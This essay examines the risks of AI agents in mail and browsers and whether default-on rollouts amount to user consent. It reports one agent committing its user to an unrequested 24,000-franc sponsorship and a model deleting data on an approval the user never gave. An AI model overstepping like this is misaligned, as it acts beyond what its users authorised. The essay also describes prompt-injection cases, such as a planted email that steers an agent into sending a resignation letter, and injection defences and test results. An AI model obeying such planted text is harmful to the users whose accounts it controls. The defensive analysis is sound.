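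In September, the researcher Patrick Wardle demonstrated that malware on a Mac could redirect what the user dictated to Muse, add instructions and steal the token that signs the user in, according to The Hacker News' *One Hidden Meta Muse Setting Could Let Attackers Turn the AI Assistant* (2026). The attacker must already be able to run code on the Mac, so the flaw in Muse is not itself a way into the computer. macOS normally keeps such malware away from other apps' files and the microphone, but Muse has whatever access its owner gave it. Wardle also used a stolen token to make Muse report the location of his iPhone. In his tests, Muse drafted messages but did not send them.

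Wardle published without telling Meta first because he wanted users to know of the risk and thought publicity would get the bug fixed sooner. Meta then released an update. Apple acted on a different complaint, from a magazine columnist who accused Muse of reading his private chats. In November, Apple gave Mac users more control over how agents use their data.

### The people in users' lives

Bystanders have the least choice about Muse. TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) examined the agent's internal instructions, which users can open in its file browser, and found that Muse keeps pages about people a user mentions or corresponds with, whether or not those people use Muse. It updates the pages every hour. A page can record how two people met, what they have in common and what they have quarrelled about.

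Meta did not dispute these findings. It said that Muse remembers what users choose to share about other people, and that users can tell it to forget particular things. If Ana used Muse, she could ask it to forget Ben's test results, but Ben could not. Krištopaitytė (2026) writes in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users* that non-users have no way to opt out.

These pages could also help a thief who broke into an account. Ana's mailbox may hold twelve years of scattered remarks about Ben, which a thief would have to search for. With one of these pages, the thief would find much of that material already gathered. No one has reported a theft of this kind. Meta says that it keeps the data out of its advertising system and out of reach of other users' agents, and that it will offer encryption that prevents even Meta from reading it. That option was not yet available when TIME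 published in October.

On 23 November, Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, announced that he was leading a multi-state investigation of Muse. MadRobot's *Montana leads a multi-state probe into Meta’s Muse AI agent* (2026) reports that his office had demanded Meta's documents on how it uses Muse data, on profiles "for every person in the user's life" and on use by minors. Meta had 30 days, until late December, to respond. The announcement did not name the other states.

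Knudsen was acting on press reports, and his request for evidence does not add any. People have already begun to confuse those reports with one another. 96.7 KISS FM's *Montana AG Knudsen Opens Multistate Probe Into Meta's Muse AI Over Privacy* (2026) describes Muse as exposing details such as bank balances through shared chat links. In the Reuters story, the balances appeared in an employee's own chat, and the shared links exposed different conversations. Even if the balances turn out to be invented, the shared chats were a real exposure. Meta's documents could establish what reporters could not, including whether any balance belonged to a real customer.

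### How many people came to harm?

Most of the evidence in the table comes from demonstrations. EchoLeak, the browser extension and Wardle's attack show that harm was possible under certain conditions, some as demanding as having malware on the victim's computer, but not that anyone was harmed. Researchers also choose what to attack and publish what works, so a count of their successes would reflect their interests more than users' risks.

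A breach notice is stronger evidence, because a firm has little reason to report a breach that didn't happen. Meta's notices about Instagram make it probable that outsiders took over thousands of accounts. None of the six rollouts in the table has led to a publicly known breach notice. That could mean that attackers did little damage, or that the firms didn't detect it.

Neither type of evidence gives a rate, which needs a count of people harmed and a count of people exposed over the same period. Muse comes closest to having both. 96.7 KISS FM gives an estimate of 11.2 million accounts, and Reuters reviewed a little over two dozen posts. Dividing one figure by the other would produce a tiny, meaningless fraction, because Meta employees wrote the posts, many in a group that exists to collect complaints, and they may have been using different versions of the app. The 6,800 shared chats don't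 give a rate either, because nobody has published how many chats users shared in total or how many people the exposed ones belonged to.

Even Meta's count of 20,225 Instagram accounts doesn't give a rate. That would require dividing it by the number of accounts without two-factor authentication, since only those could be taken over in this way. Laboratory tests, such as the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, report rates, but only per attempt. Converting those to a risk per user would require knowing how often real attackers try.

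No usable public incident rate appears to exist for any of these products. A useful rate would be something like confirmed compromises per million users per month, compared with the same rate for similar accounts without the feature. The firms hold most of the data needed to calculate this, and outsiders have almost none of it.

### Fewer victims or fewer users?

Opt-in features have more reported problems, but this comparison can't isolate the effect of the default because it is mostly between a powerful agent and a more limited assistant. People chose to install Muse, which has the longest list of complaints. Google allegedly imposed Gemini on all of its mail users, and no attack on them has come to light. But Muse can shop, send messages and control smart-home devices. It was also new, and Meta's employees had a dedicated place to complain about it.

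Suppose a hypothetical mail service has 100 million users. If its assistant is on by default, 80 million leave it on, and if it is opt-in, 5 million turn it on. Each year, attackers harm one in every 100,000 people who have it on. The default-on rollout then has 800 victims a year and the opt-in rollout has 50. On these assumptions, opt-in has fewer victims only because fewer people have the assistant on, since each of them faces the same risk in either rollout.

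In practice the risk per user would probably change too, though the direction is hard to predict. An attacker who sends the same email to everyone would reach an assistant in 80% of mailboxes under default-on and in 5% under opt-in. Opt-in would therefore make the attack less profitable, and fewer criminals might try it. But people who seek out an agent may connect it to more of their accounts than people who leave it on by default. Muse's users seem to have given it a lot of access, some of it without realising.

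Reducing the number of users exposed is also a substantial benefit. In the example, default-on gives the assistant to 75 million people who would not have turned it on themselves. Opt-in spares them the risk to their own mailboxes, whether or not it changes the risk for the remaining 5 million.

It does much less for bystanders. Suppose Ben has sent private messages to 100 people on this service, and each of them has a 5% chance of having turned the assistant on, independently of the others. The chance that none of them has is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, so Ben's messages are almost certain to be within reach of at least one assistant. He still benefits, because about 5 of his correspondents would have the assistant on instead of 80, but he can't find out which 5.

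A firm could measure most of this. Large services often release a new feature to a small share of accounts first, so they could compare account takeovers and leaks in that group with those in other accounts. Google, Microsoft and Meta have not published such a comparison for any of the features in the table.

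## Which precautions were available, and how well do they work?

An address check on every route to a password reset would completely fix the bug in Meta's support tool. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that prompt injection, the kind of attack used on Ana's mailbox, may never have such a fix, and advised security teams to beware of any product that claims to "stop" it.

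A deployer that cannot prevent an assistant from being deceived can still control what the assistant can do. David C recommends doing this mainly with ordinary code, and assuming that an attacker may gain direct use of every tool the model can call.

### Limits outside the model

For Postbox, that assumption means a stranger can search twelve years of Ana's mail and send out whatever turns up. The firm could let the assistant read only new messages. This would have kept the bank statements out of reach, but Ana couldn't ask the assistant what her lease says about pets. Or Postbox could have the assistant save drafts instead of sending messages. Ana would have to click once to send each one, but this would stop the theft as long as the assistant has no other way to send data out.

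The limits can also change with the task. David C relays a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes a party's text, its privileges drop to that party's. A stranger can't search Ana's mailbox, so the assistant can't either while the stranger's newsletter is in its input. It can use its tools again when it works only from Ana's own words. The rule is simple and strict, but it blocks some of the jobs people most want done, such as answering a plumber's email with a detail from an older one.

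Ordinary code can enforce narrower rules too. Postbox could block the assistant from writing to anyone Ana has never written to, or cap the number of messages it sends in an hour. The rule about new recipients would have stopped this theft, but it would fail against an attacker who had taken over a friend's account.

Meta's address check could have eliminated the vulnerability for owners who still had their old email account, and Meta could have tested the check automatically before every release. For other owners, Meta would have had to rely on the same imperfect identity checks as a bank, because impostors can fake some kinds of proof.

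### Asking before acting

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a test of the agent in Atlas, the company's web browser. The user asked for an out-of-office reply, but a planted email caused the agent to send the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead. OpenAI has since trained the agent against such attacks. It also says that its agents are designed to ask for confirmation before certain consequential actions, such as buying something or sending an email, which would let most people catch a resignation letter they hadn't asked for.

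Confirmation also helps when there is no attacker. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) recounts a New York Times report about Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He told the organisers that he couldn't pay, they threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Asking him before agreeing would have prevented this, though the agent would have had to wait until morning for his answer.

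When a user is asked to confirm an action, ordinary code should display the real recipient and attachment and take the approval directly from the user's click. In the successful attacks that Dziemian and colleagues counted, the agent's final answer usually gave the user no sign of the attack, so a deceived model may also misdescribe what it is about to do. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found a case in its own internal use where a model went ahead with a deletion based on an approval the user had never written. Such workarounds appeared in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored.

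People also get tired of being asked for approval. Someone who has approved forty harmless messages will probably approve the next without reading it, so a firm should save the question for acts that are hard to undo. The question also has to reach the right person. On Instagram, the thief was the one in the chat and would have confirmed everything. Meta could have sent a warning to the owner's existing address and waited a day before allowing the reset. That delay would have been a real nuisance for people who were locked out, but some of them already faced waits of weeks.

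### Keeping strangers' text away from the tools

The most ambitious designs try to build the system so that deceiving the AI does no harm. David C points to an early example, CaMeL, from Google and the Swiss university ETH Zurich, described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025).

Suppose Ana asks Postbox to send Ben the date of a family dinner, which their cousin has emailed her. In CaMeL, a planning model receives only Ana's request and writes a short program to find the cousin's email, extract the date and send it to Ben. A separate reading model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the date. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks the data against security rules before anything leaves the account. Instructions planted in the email may make the reading model return the wrong date, but they cannot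 add a step that sends out bank statements, because the planning model finished the program before any model read the email.

On AgentDojo, a standard test with 97 tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with this protection, compared with 84% for an undefended system. The protection therefore prevented the agent from completing about one in twelve of the tasks it could otherwise do. That seems a small loss in return for a guarantee that doesn't depend on the model detecting an attack.

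The guarantee covers which actions the agent takes and where data may go, but not whether the text it produces is true. A planted email could still make a summary leave out a contract deadline. The design also works poorly if Ana says "do whatever the school's email asks", because nobody can write the program before reading the email. And somebody has to write the security rules for every tool, which is harder for an agent that can use any website than for a mail assistant with four functions.

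### Trained resistance and filters

A deployer that wants its assistant to read mail from strangers and act freely on it must rely more on the model's own resistance and on filters around the model. Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on both. A June 2026 VentureBeat comparison found that Anthropic reported injection tests for four kinds of use, while OpenAI reported one score, for one kind of use, based on known attacks, and Google reported none.

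Anthropic uses two filters. One checks content that the model's tools bring in, such as a web page, and flags text that looks like a planted instruction. The other blocks actions that look dangerous. The table draws on the company's July report on Claude Opus 5 and on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September. The browser tests used both filters, while the coding and computer-use tests used only the filter for incoming content. All the figures are for models that reason before answering.

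| Test | Model | Successful attempts without filters | Successful attempts with filters | Scenarios broken at least once, without and with filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser, July (10 attempts per scenario) | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% | 81 and 1 of 129 |
| Browser, July | Opus 5 | 3.70% | 0% | 11 and 0 of 129 |
| Browser, September (10 attempts per scenario) | Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 0% | 10 and 0 of 110 |
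| Computer use, September (200 attempts per scenario) | Fable 5.1 | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 and 2 of 14 |
| Coding, stronger attacker, September (200 attempts per scenario) | Opus 5 | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 and 40 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker, September | Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 38 and 36 of 40 |

The browser results are very good, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* described July's result of zero failures as a possible solution to the biggest security flaw in AI agents. An attacker who worked directly against the current model and its filters might do better than the September test suggests, because Anthropic's testers reused attacks they had developed against an older model, Opus 4.7. Even for attacks like those tested, zero failures in 110 scenarios is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 3%.

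How well the filter works depends heavily on the attacker. In the coding tests, the security company Gray Swan used an automated attacker that it had trained on the same 40 scenarios. The filter cut Fable 5.1's failures per attempt by more than three quarters, but it stopped every attempt in only two more scenarios because the attacker could keep trying. If each attempt has a 12.8% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.872^10, or about 75%.

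Anthropic calls this a stress test rather than a forecast, arguing that real attackers usually don't know the system they are attacking and that repeated attempts make them easier to catch. That argument is fair for a company's private coding agent, but less reassuring for a mass-market mail service, where an attacker could open an account and practise on it. Postbox would then have to notice the practice, which is one reason David C advises firms to treat failed tool calls as possible signs that someone is preparing an attack.

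The September report also showed a problem with testing a model apart from its product. In July, Anthropic reported that an earlier version of the coding attacker succeeded in 0.56% of attempts against Opus 5 without the filter. In September the figure was 2.68%. Unlike the July figure, it included requests that a different safeguard, meant to prevent help with hacking, had passed to the older Opus 4.8. The older model answered 57% of the requests sent to Opus 5 in that test, which probably explains most of the rise. In the stronger coding test, every successful attack on Fable 5.1 came through the older model, and none succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The newer model is evidently much harder to attack, but customers also receive answers from the older one.

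Choosing a model is a precaution, and it can matter more than anything the deployer adds afterwards. Gray Swan also runs a benchmark built with the British and American government AI institutes and several developers. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 1.0% of cases against Fable 5.1, 9.2% against the best model from another company, and between 24% and 53% against most others. The rates also depend on the version of the test. Opus 5's rose from 2.0% in July to 4.8% in September, after Gray Swan had added scenarios and attacks, so a deployer that chose a model based on the July figure would have needed to check again within two months.

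Knowing that a product has safeguards doesn't show how well they work. In an earlier browser test, Anthropic found that its old safeguards only reduced the attack success rate against Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 7.6%, while improved ones reduced it to 1.4%. The published injection results also leave out how often the filters block harmless work, so deployers can't use them to judge how much the filters reduce usefulness, as they can with CaMeL's results.

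### Releasing slowly and stopping quickly

Anthropic developed those improved safeguards after releasing its browser extension as a preview. A staged release like this limits how many people a fault can affect while the firm learns from it. But it delays the feature for everyone else, and the early users bear the risk, so they should be volunteers.

Small pilots can find common faults but usually miss rare attacks. At the hypothetical rate used earlier, one victim a year for every 100,000 people with the assistant on, a one-month pilot with 50,000 users would produce 0.04 victims on average. Postbox would therefore learn almost nothing about that risk from a pilot with no victims. Criminals may also wait until a feature has enough users to be worth attacking. The firm needs to attack its own product during the pilot and keep watching for attacks after the launch.

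OpenAI does the first of these with a model trained to find attacks. This automated attacker drafts a text to plant, tests it on a simulated copy of the agent, and revises it before trying it for real. It also has access to the agent's private reasoning, which gives it an advantage over outside attackers. When the automated attacker found a new class of attacks, OpenAI trained the agent to resist them and gave the new version to all Atlas users. OpenAI's description of this work doesn't include attack success rates from before and after the update, so it is hard to tell how much safer the update made users.

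For the Instagram tool, a simple alarm on reset links sent to unfamiliar addresses would have been enough. Meta was able to shut the tool off but did so only after 44 days. At the average rate of about 460 takeovers a day, an alarm and shut-off on the second day would have kept the total under a thousand.

Shutting down a feature also harms legitimate users, as when people locked out of Instagram for honest reasons lost their quickest way back in. A firm that has kept an older recovery route running can justify switching off the new one sooner and on weaker evidence. The shutdown must also disable the underlying function, because removing a button from the chat does not stop other software from calling the same code.

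### Helping victims

A firm can start helping users before it knows that anything is wrong. When someone resets a password or changes a recovery address, an automatic message to the address that was already on file lets the owner object within minutes. The message should include a link that freezes the account, because an owner who learns of a theft but can't reach anyone is not much better off. Staffing the response after that is the hard part, because a firm that automates support to save money may have cut the staff it needs after an attack.

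Meta's formal notice came 19 days after it discovered the breach, and the company did not know what the intruders had read. Better records would have helped. Yao says a reasonable developer should provide logs that investigators can use, and David C suggests that firms may need to record the model's full input and output as well as every use of a tool. With such a log, Postbox could tell Ana which bank statements had left her account, and tell Ben whether his test results had gone with them.

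For a mail assistant, however, a full log is a second copy of people's private mail, which would also be a target for thieves. Postbox could permanently record which messages the assistant opened and where it sent data, but delete the text of the messages after a few weeks. It would lose some ability to reconstruct old attacks but could still identify most of the people affected.

### Should a firm release a feature whose risk it cannot remove?

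The large firms admit that some risk will remain. OpenAI's security chief called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem" in a launch statement that Willison quoted. OpenAI later wrote that the problem was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and that Atlas's agent mode "expands the security threat surface". Google describes its defences for Gmail and its other office software as continuous mitigation, and Microsoft warned Windows users that planted text could override an agent's instructions. None of these firms concluded that it should withdraw its agents.

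Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, reported that OpenAI's admission raised doubts about whether agents can ever operate safely across the open web. Some critics go further and say that nobody should deploy a system with a known vulnerability that nobody can fix. As a general rule, this would forbid far too much. A firm could not offer Ana a mailbox, because email has carried scams for decades. It could not offer browsers or human support either, because browsers need constant security updates and support staff fall for impostors.

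OpenAI itself likens prompt injection to scams and social engineering on the web. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because a planted instruction can work even when Ana does nothing wrong, or nothing at all. A scam email works only if she falls for it, and she can become more careful over the years. OpenAI hopes that people will eventually trust its agent as they would a competent, security-aware colleague. Willison objects that he would lend a friend his logged-in browser only because the friend would face social consequences for abusing it, and an AI system faces none.

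The web's older risks also became manageable partly because engineers built firm barriers, though often late. David C recalls that SQL injection came to light in the 1990s and that attacks peaked around 2010, when few of the websites at risk had protected themselves. Better defaults came only after a decade of break-ins and leaks. David C fears a similar wave of breaches if firms build language models into most of their software without designing for prompt injection. The web's history shows that people can live with imperfect security, but much of what engineers learned came from attacks that harmed users, and firms launching agents today already know those lessons.

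David C asks for restraint only where the remaining risk would be intolerable, not for a general ban, so the answer depends on what an attacker could still do once every practical limit is in place. If Postbox's assistant could only summarise new mail and save drafts, the worst likely result would be a misleading summary or a bad draft, and a mail provider could reasonably accept that. Ana's version could search everything and send it to anyone without asking her. The analogy with email is a weak defence of that version, because Postbox could have removed most of the danger by giving up one tool.

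## Does a default setting or a warning amount to consent?

Suppose Postbox keeps the send tool, and a stranger uses a newsletter to get Ana's bank statements out of her mailbox. When she complains, the firm replies that it emailed her a notice about the assistant and gave her a switch, which she left on. That would be a good reply if leaving the switch on meant she had consented, just as a boxer has no grounds to complain about a broken nose because he agreed to be hit.

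Philosophers have worked out the conditions of consent mostly for medicine. Dougherty (2020), in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*, defines valid consent as consent that releases someone from a duty, and gives a common list of requirements: the person asking must disclose the relevant facts, and the person asked must understand them, be capable of deciding, choose voluntarily and give consent.

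Dougherty intends the article's main claims to apply outside medicine too, but not every software update is as serious as an operation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, the case for requiring full consent is stronger the greater the risk and impact of a proposal, and the greater the conflict of interest of the person making it.

### Three rollouts against the conditions

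The table applies to cases where Postbox is honest and the account holder is capable of deciding. Some account holders are young children or have dementia, and they may not be able to give valid consent through a switch, whichever way the firm sets it.

| Condition | Opt-in, with an explanation beside the switch | Default-on, with an emailed notice | No switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Met if the text covers what the feature can reach, what it can do and what can go wrong | Met at best for people who see the notice | Often missing, since users have nothing to decide |
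| Understanding | Uncertain | Unlikely for most people | Unlikely |
| Voluntary choice | Met if users who decline lose nothing else | Met if turning it off is easy and costs nothing else | Doubtful if users can refuse only by leaving |
| An act of agreement | Met | Missing, unless silence has an accepted meaning | Missing |

People can consent without saying or signing anything. A patient who holds out an arm to a nurse with a syringe consents, because both know what is about to happen and the patient could still pull the arm away. Silence can also be consent where a convention gives it that meaning. But Ana may never have opened the notice, and mail users have no convention that leaving a setting alone permits a new program to send mail in their name.

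Postbox can ask Ana for consent the next time she logs in, so it cannot rely on the argument that she would have agreed. Doctors can reason that way about unconscious patients in an emergency because they have no way to ask them.

Without a switch to turn the assistant off, the firm might say that Ana agreed to it by keeping her account, since nobody forced her to stay. Even if staying was her only tolerable option, that wouldn't necessarily make her choice involuntary. A patient who must take an unpleasant drug or die can still consent to the drug, because the doctor didn't cause the illness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a proposal that consent fails when the offer itself unfairly takes options away. Postbox took away Ana's option of a mailbox without an assistant. To get that back, she would have to move twelve years of mail and change her address with every service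 that sends her password resets. Removing an option isn't always unfair, since firms may retire old versions of their products, but here Ana has to accept a new danger to keep what she already had.

### What a default does to people's answers

Whether people say yes can depend heavily on what happens if they say nothing. Johnson and Goldstein (2003), in *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, asked three groups online about organ donation. When people had to opt in, 42% agreed to be donors. When they counted as donors unless they opted out, 82% stayed donors. A third group had to choose yes or no, and 79% agreed. *In the Literature* (2005), an article in the American Medical Association's ethics journal, notes that the sample was small.

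For about 40 people in every 100, the answer depended on the default, so their answer is weak evidence of what they want. But it favours Postbox that the share who agreed to donate under opt-out was close to the share who agreed when they had to choose, while opt-in missed many willing donors.

A mail provider could run the same test on its own users before a launch. If 75% of the users who have to choose want the assistant, turning it on by default gives most people what they want. If only 10% do, most of the people who leave it on probably never looked at the setting. Even the 75% couldn't consent for Ana, but their choices would make Postbox's guess about her more reasonable.

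The same article compared European countries and found consent rates of about 4% to 28% in four opt-in countries and 86% to almost 100% in seven opt-out countries. Collins, in *Does presuming you can take a person’s organs save lives?*, complains that famous writers misread this chart, and quotes Dan Ariely as saying it shows how many people are willing to donate. In an opt-out country, the figure includes everyone who has not objected, even people who have never thought about the matter. Calling it a consent rate assumes that silence is consent, which Postbox would have to prove. Relatives have the last word on donation in most countries, and *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019) treats presumed consent as one of many factors that affect actual donations.

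Defaults affect other choices too. In a pension study described in *The Limits of Defaults* (2021), 86% of new employees joined a retirement plan when joining was the default, and 50% joined when it was not. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 datasets covering 73,675 people. On yes-or-no choices, making an option the default raised its uptake by 27 percentage points on average. Results varied widely across the datasets, with 46 showing a clearly positive effect, ten showing no clear effect and two showing the opposite effect. The researchers stopped searching for studies in May 2017, so their analysis does not cover today's AI assistants.

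An average like this can be too high if journals mostly publish studies that find an effect. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for this and found that, if anything, studies with large effects were missing, though they warned that such checks are unreliable when results vary so much.

Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reached a much more sceptical conclusion after reanalysing a larger collection of studies of "nudges", which are changes in how a choice is presented. After they corrected for missing studies, the average effect fell from 0.43 standard deviations to 0.04. For the group of nudges that includes defaults, it fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with a plausible range from zero to 0.43. They judged the evidence on that group inconclusive.

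Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) argues that an average near zero can hide many real effects. The correction assumes that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve, so it implies many unpublished studies in which nudges backfired, and those studies may not exist. The same model still implies an average of 0.26 among effects in the expected direction. Defaults therefore probably matter in many settings, but this literature does not justify assuming a 27-point effect for a mail assistant.

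The argument about consent doesn't depend on a precise figure for the effect of defaults. If Postbox resists making its assistant opt-in because fewer people would use it, the firm is counting on people who would not have turned it on themselves.

Jachimowicz and colleagues found that defaults had larger effects when people took them as recommendations. Ana may leave the assistant on because she assumes that Postbox has checked it and thinks it is good for her. If so, she is trusting the firm to have been careful, and it can't use that trust as an excuse if it wasn't.

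### How much do users understand?

People who use AI agents often have to guess what happens to their data. In *PrivWeb* (2025), some participants thought that agents that operate a computer screen used their data to train products, and others thought the data went to cloud servers, but neither group had evidence for its belief.

Professionals also have gaps in their understanding of agents. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and surveyed another 115. The practitioners generally understood what they could see, such as the files an agent had changed, but were less sure how it used data and made decisions behind the scenes. Most of them used coding agents and had tools for reviewing the agent's work, which gave them more information than the typical mail user has.

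Warnings seem to help less than a firm might hope. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people do office-style tasks with agents that the researchers had secretly compromised. In one task, the agent leaked information by email and deleted the evidence. Afterwards, 8.6% of participants who saw a disclaimer once at the start reported noticing something odd, compared with 20% of those who saw a reminder beside every answer and 25% of those who got an alert that interrupted them when the output was suspicious.

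Only 24% noticed the disclaimer. In the mail task, even the interrupting alert raised detection only from 9.3% to 15%, probably because checking an email properly takes effort. About three quarters of participants were confident beforehand that they could spot problems with AI, but they did no better than the others. People who missed an attack often trusted the agent more after seeing the stronger warnings, because they took the warnings as a sign of a well-made system.

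The paper gives two conflicting sets of group sizes, so its exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. Missing an attack is also different from misunderstanding the risk. Ana could know that newsletters can carry hidden instructions and still miss one while looking for a dinner date. The 24% figure is more relevant to consent, because a disclaimer can't inform the roughly three quarters of people who overlook it.

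Dougherty argues that consent doesn't require every user to understand prompt injection. People who tick a box without reading terms of reasonable length are responsible for their own ignorance, as long as the other party did its duty to disclose, because they could have read the facts and chose not to.

An unread warning does much more to support a claim of consent when the feature is opt-in than when it is on by default. If Postbox puts four plain sentences beside the switch and Ana skips them on her way to turning it on, she can hardly complain that nobody told her. But if Postbox turns the feature on itself and emails a notice that she overlooks among forty other messages, she has not chosen to remain ignorant, because she never knew there was anything to read.

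### What default-on does for people

Users get some of the best protections on the internet, usually without choosing them. Security updates install automatically overnight, and spam filters catch scams before users see them. If a provider made its spam filter opt-in, it would stay off for people who have never heard of phishing, and they probably need it most.

Two-factor authentication would probably have stopped the Instagram takeovers, but Meta left it to account owners to turn on. This formally respected their choices but did not protect them.

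An AI feature can also be most useful to the people least likely to look for it. Someone with poor eyesight might depend on spoken summaries. Someone who is ill and has 900 unread messages might miss a letter about their benefits unless an assistant finds it. An opt-in assistant mainly reaches confident people who enjoy exploring settings, much as the opt-in pension plan missed employees who later needed the money.

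Asking more often also doesn't guarantee more consent. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) cites earlier research in which people overwhelmed by prompts granted too many permissions. Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents, which tended either to interrupt constantly or to leave the decision to an automatic reviewer that users could barely inspect or control. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. The participants had explicitly approved most of the actions in which the agent went too far. Those approvals would look like consent in a log, though many may have been habit.

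*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) studied how people decide which data an agent may use, so that software could make those decisions for them. This could spare Ana many pointless questions. But the software would only be predicting that she would agree, which is not consent, and if the prediction is wrong, she may not find out until her data has been shared.

These are strong arguments for defaults in general, but they support a default-on mail assistant less well. A spam filter and a second login step make Ana safer, and the usual drawback is a message in the wrong folder or a few extra seconds. Postbox's assistant offers her convenience but makes her mailbox easier to steal from. Postbox would have a much better case for turning the assistant on by default if it had evidence that the assistant reduced her total risk, for example by catching more scams than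 it let through.

Postbox could also address the worry about inattentive users by requiring everyone to answer one yes-or-no question at login, like the one Johnson and Goldstein asked their third group. That would reach people who never open the settings page. One question about a major new feature is a small burden compared with forty approvals a day.

### Who gains from silence?

When an assistant is on by default, people who miss the notice, don't understand it or can't find the setting all count as users, so the firm benefits from their confusion. Postbox writes the notice and decides where the setting goes, and it has little reason to make either clear. If Google turned Gemini on for users, the text beside the switch is confusing, because it is written as if they had turned it on themselves.

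Opt-in makes the firm persuade people to turn a feature on. The firm may exaggerate the benefits or ask again every week until people give in, but users can at least ignore the sales pitch without their mail being exposed.

Postbox gains from its spam filter too, since people like clean mailboxes. So a default isn't suspect just because the firm profits from it. The problem arises when the firm keeps the gain and the user bears most of the loss. Postbox can advertise a popular new assistant, while Ana loses her bank statements. Conflicts of interest like this strengthen the case for real consent in medicine.

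Mistakes are also easier to undo when the assistant is off by default. If Ana would have liked it but never turned it on, she loses some convenience and can still turn it on later. If she would have refused it but never turned it off, and a stranger copies her letters from the clinic, turning it off won't undo the theft. Small benefits to millions of people might still outweigh a few thefts, but that would be a reason to impose the risk without Ana's consent, not evidence that she had consented.

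### Does a warning pass the risk to the user?

Critics of opt-in can reply that it only looks respectful, because once the user clicks yes to a warning, the firm can treat any harm that follows as the user's problem. The firm has engineers and attack data to help it judge the risk, while the user has a paragraph of text and wants to get on with the day. On this view, an ordinary PC owner would struggle to work out from Microsoft's warning about its Windows agents whether they are too dangerous to use.

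The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses this problem in medical research. In some studies of anonymised health records, the main risk is a data breach. Few patients could assess that risk reliably, so asking for their consent may do little to protect them. The entry suggests relying instead on legal and technical safeguards, and on democratic decisions about whatever risk is left.

An example that Dougherty takes from the philosopher Thomas Scanlon helps show what a warning can do. Officials dig up hazardous waste to move it, and a pedestrian who takes a shortcut through the site gets hurt. Whether the officials can blame the pedestrian's choice depends on whether they had a good reason to dig, took reasonable steps to reduce the danger, and told people about it. If the pedestrian went in because the officials had failed in these duties, they can't use that choice as an excuse.

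By that standard, a warning can cover only the danger that remains after the firm has done what it should to reduce it. If Postbox could have made the assistant save emails as drafts instead of sending them, at little cost, a warning that it might send mail to strangers is like a sign beside a hole that the officials should have filled. Some users will read the warning and avoid the assistant, but the warning doesn't make those who are harmed responsible for the danger.

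The text of the warning matters as well. Dougherty argues that people can sometimes accept a risk they don't fully understand, provided they know that it exists and roughly how likely and how bad it is. Postbox can say in one sentence that, at worst, a stranger could read your mail and send copies elsewhere. The likelihood is much harder to give because no usable incident rates are public. The firm could admit that it doesn't know the rate, name the protections it has added and offer the assistant without the send tool. A line such as "AI can make mistakes" does none of this, and most readers would take it to mean something like a wrong date in a summary.

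Firms also can't claim that they didn't know about prompt injection. Dougherty compares a researcher who gave patients radium in 1900, before anyone knew that its radioactivity was dangerous, with one who did the same in 2000 and didn't tell patients about the danger. Only the later researcher's silence undermines the patients' consent. A firm launching a mail agent now is in the later researcher's position, because the danger of prompt injection is public knowledge.

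Even if users are poor judges of the risk, they may still benefit from being asked. Someone who knows nothing about how language models work can sensibly decide to leave an assistant off because they don't understand it or need it. Opt-in keeps these users safe without any action on their part, while default-on requires them to learn about a feature they don't understand before they can refuse it.

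### Asking more when more is at stake

A firm could treat these features differently according to what they can do. The more an assistant can do, and the harder its actions are to undo, the stronger the case for asking first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a similar "intervention ladder" in public health, where more intrusive measures need stronger consent. Salerno and colleagues found that practitioners were fairly comfortable granting limited, low-risk access, but much less comfortable with sensitive data or destructive actions.

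For Postbox, this could mean sorting new mail into folders by default, with an obvious way to turn that off, and asking the user's permission before sending or permanently deleting messages. This seems better than asking about everything or nothing, but it has two difficulties.

Automatic security updates should be on by default, even though they can change almost anything on a computer and a faulty one can make it unusable. The simple version of the rule would make them opt-in, but they reduce the owner's risk overall and help prevent the computer from being infected and used to attack other people. The rule therefore works best for features that add risk for the people who have them in exchange for a benefit they may not want.

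The other difficulty is that a feature that only reads mail can still do permanent harm. If a stranger can steer the assistant and it has any way to send data out, it can leak what it reads, and a leak can't be undone. A designer might miss this and put mail search on the lowest step of the ladder, because searching changes nothing in the account. Postbox should instead judge each feature by the worst thing an attacker could do with it and the tools the assistant already has. Turning on search may be a serious step for an assistant that can contact people, even if it would be acceptable for one that can't.

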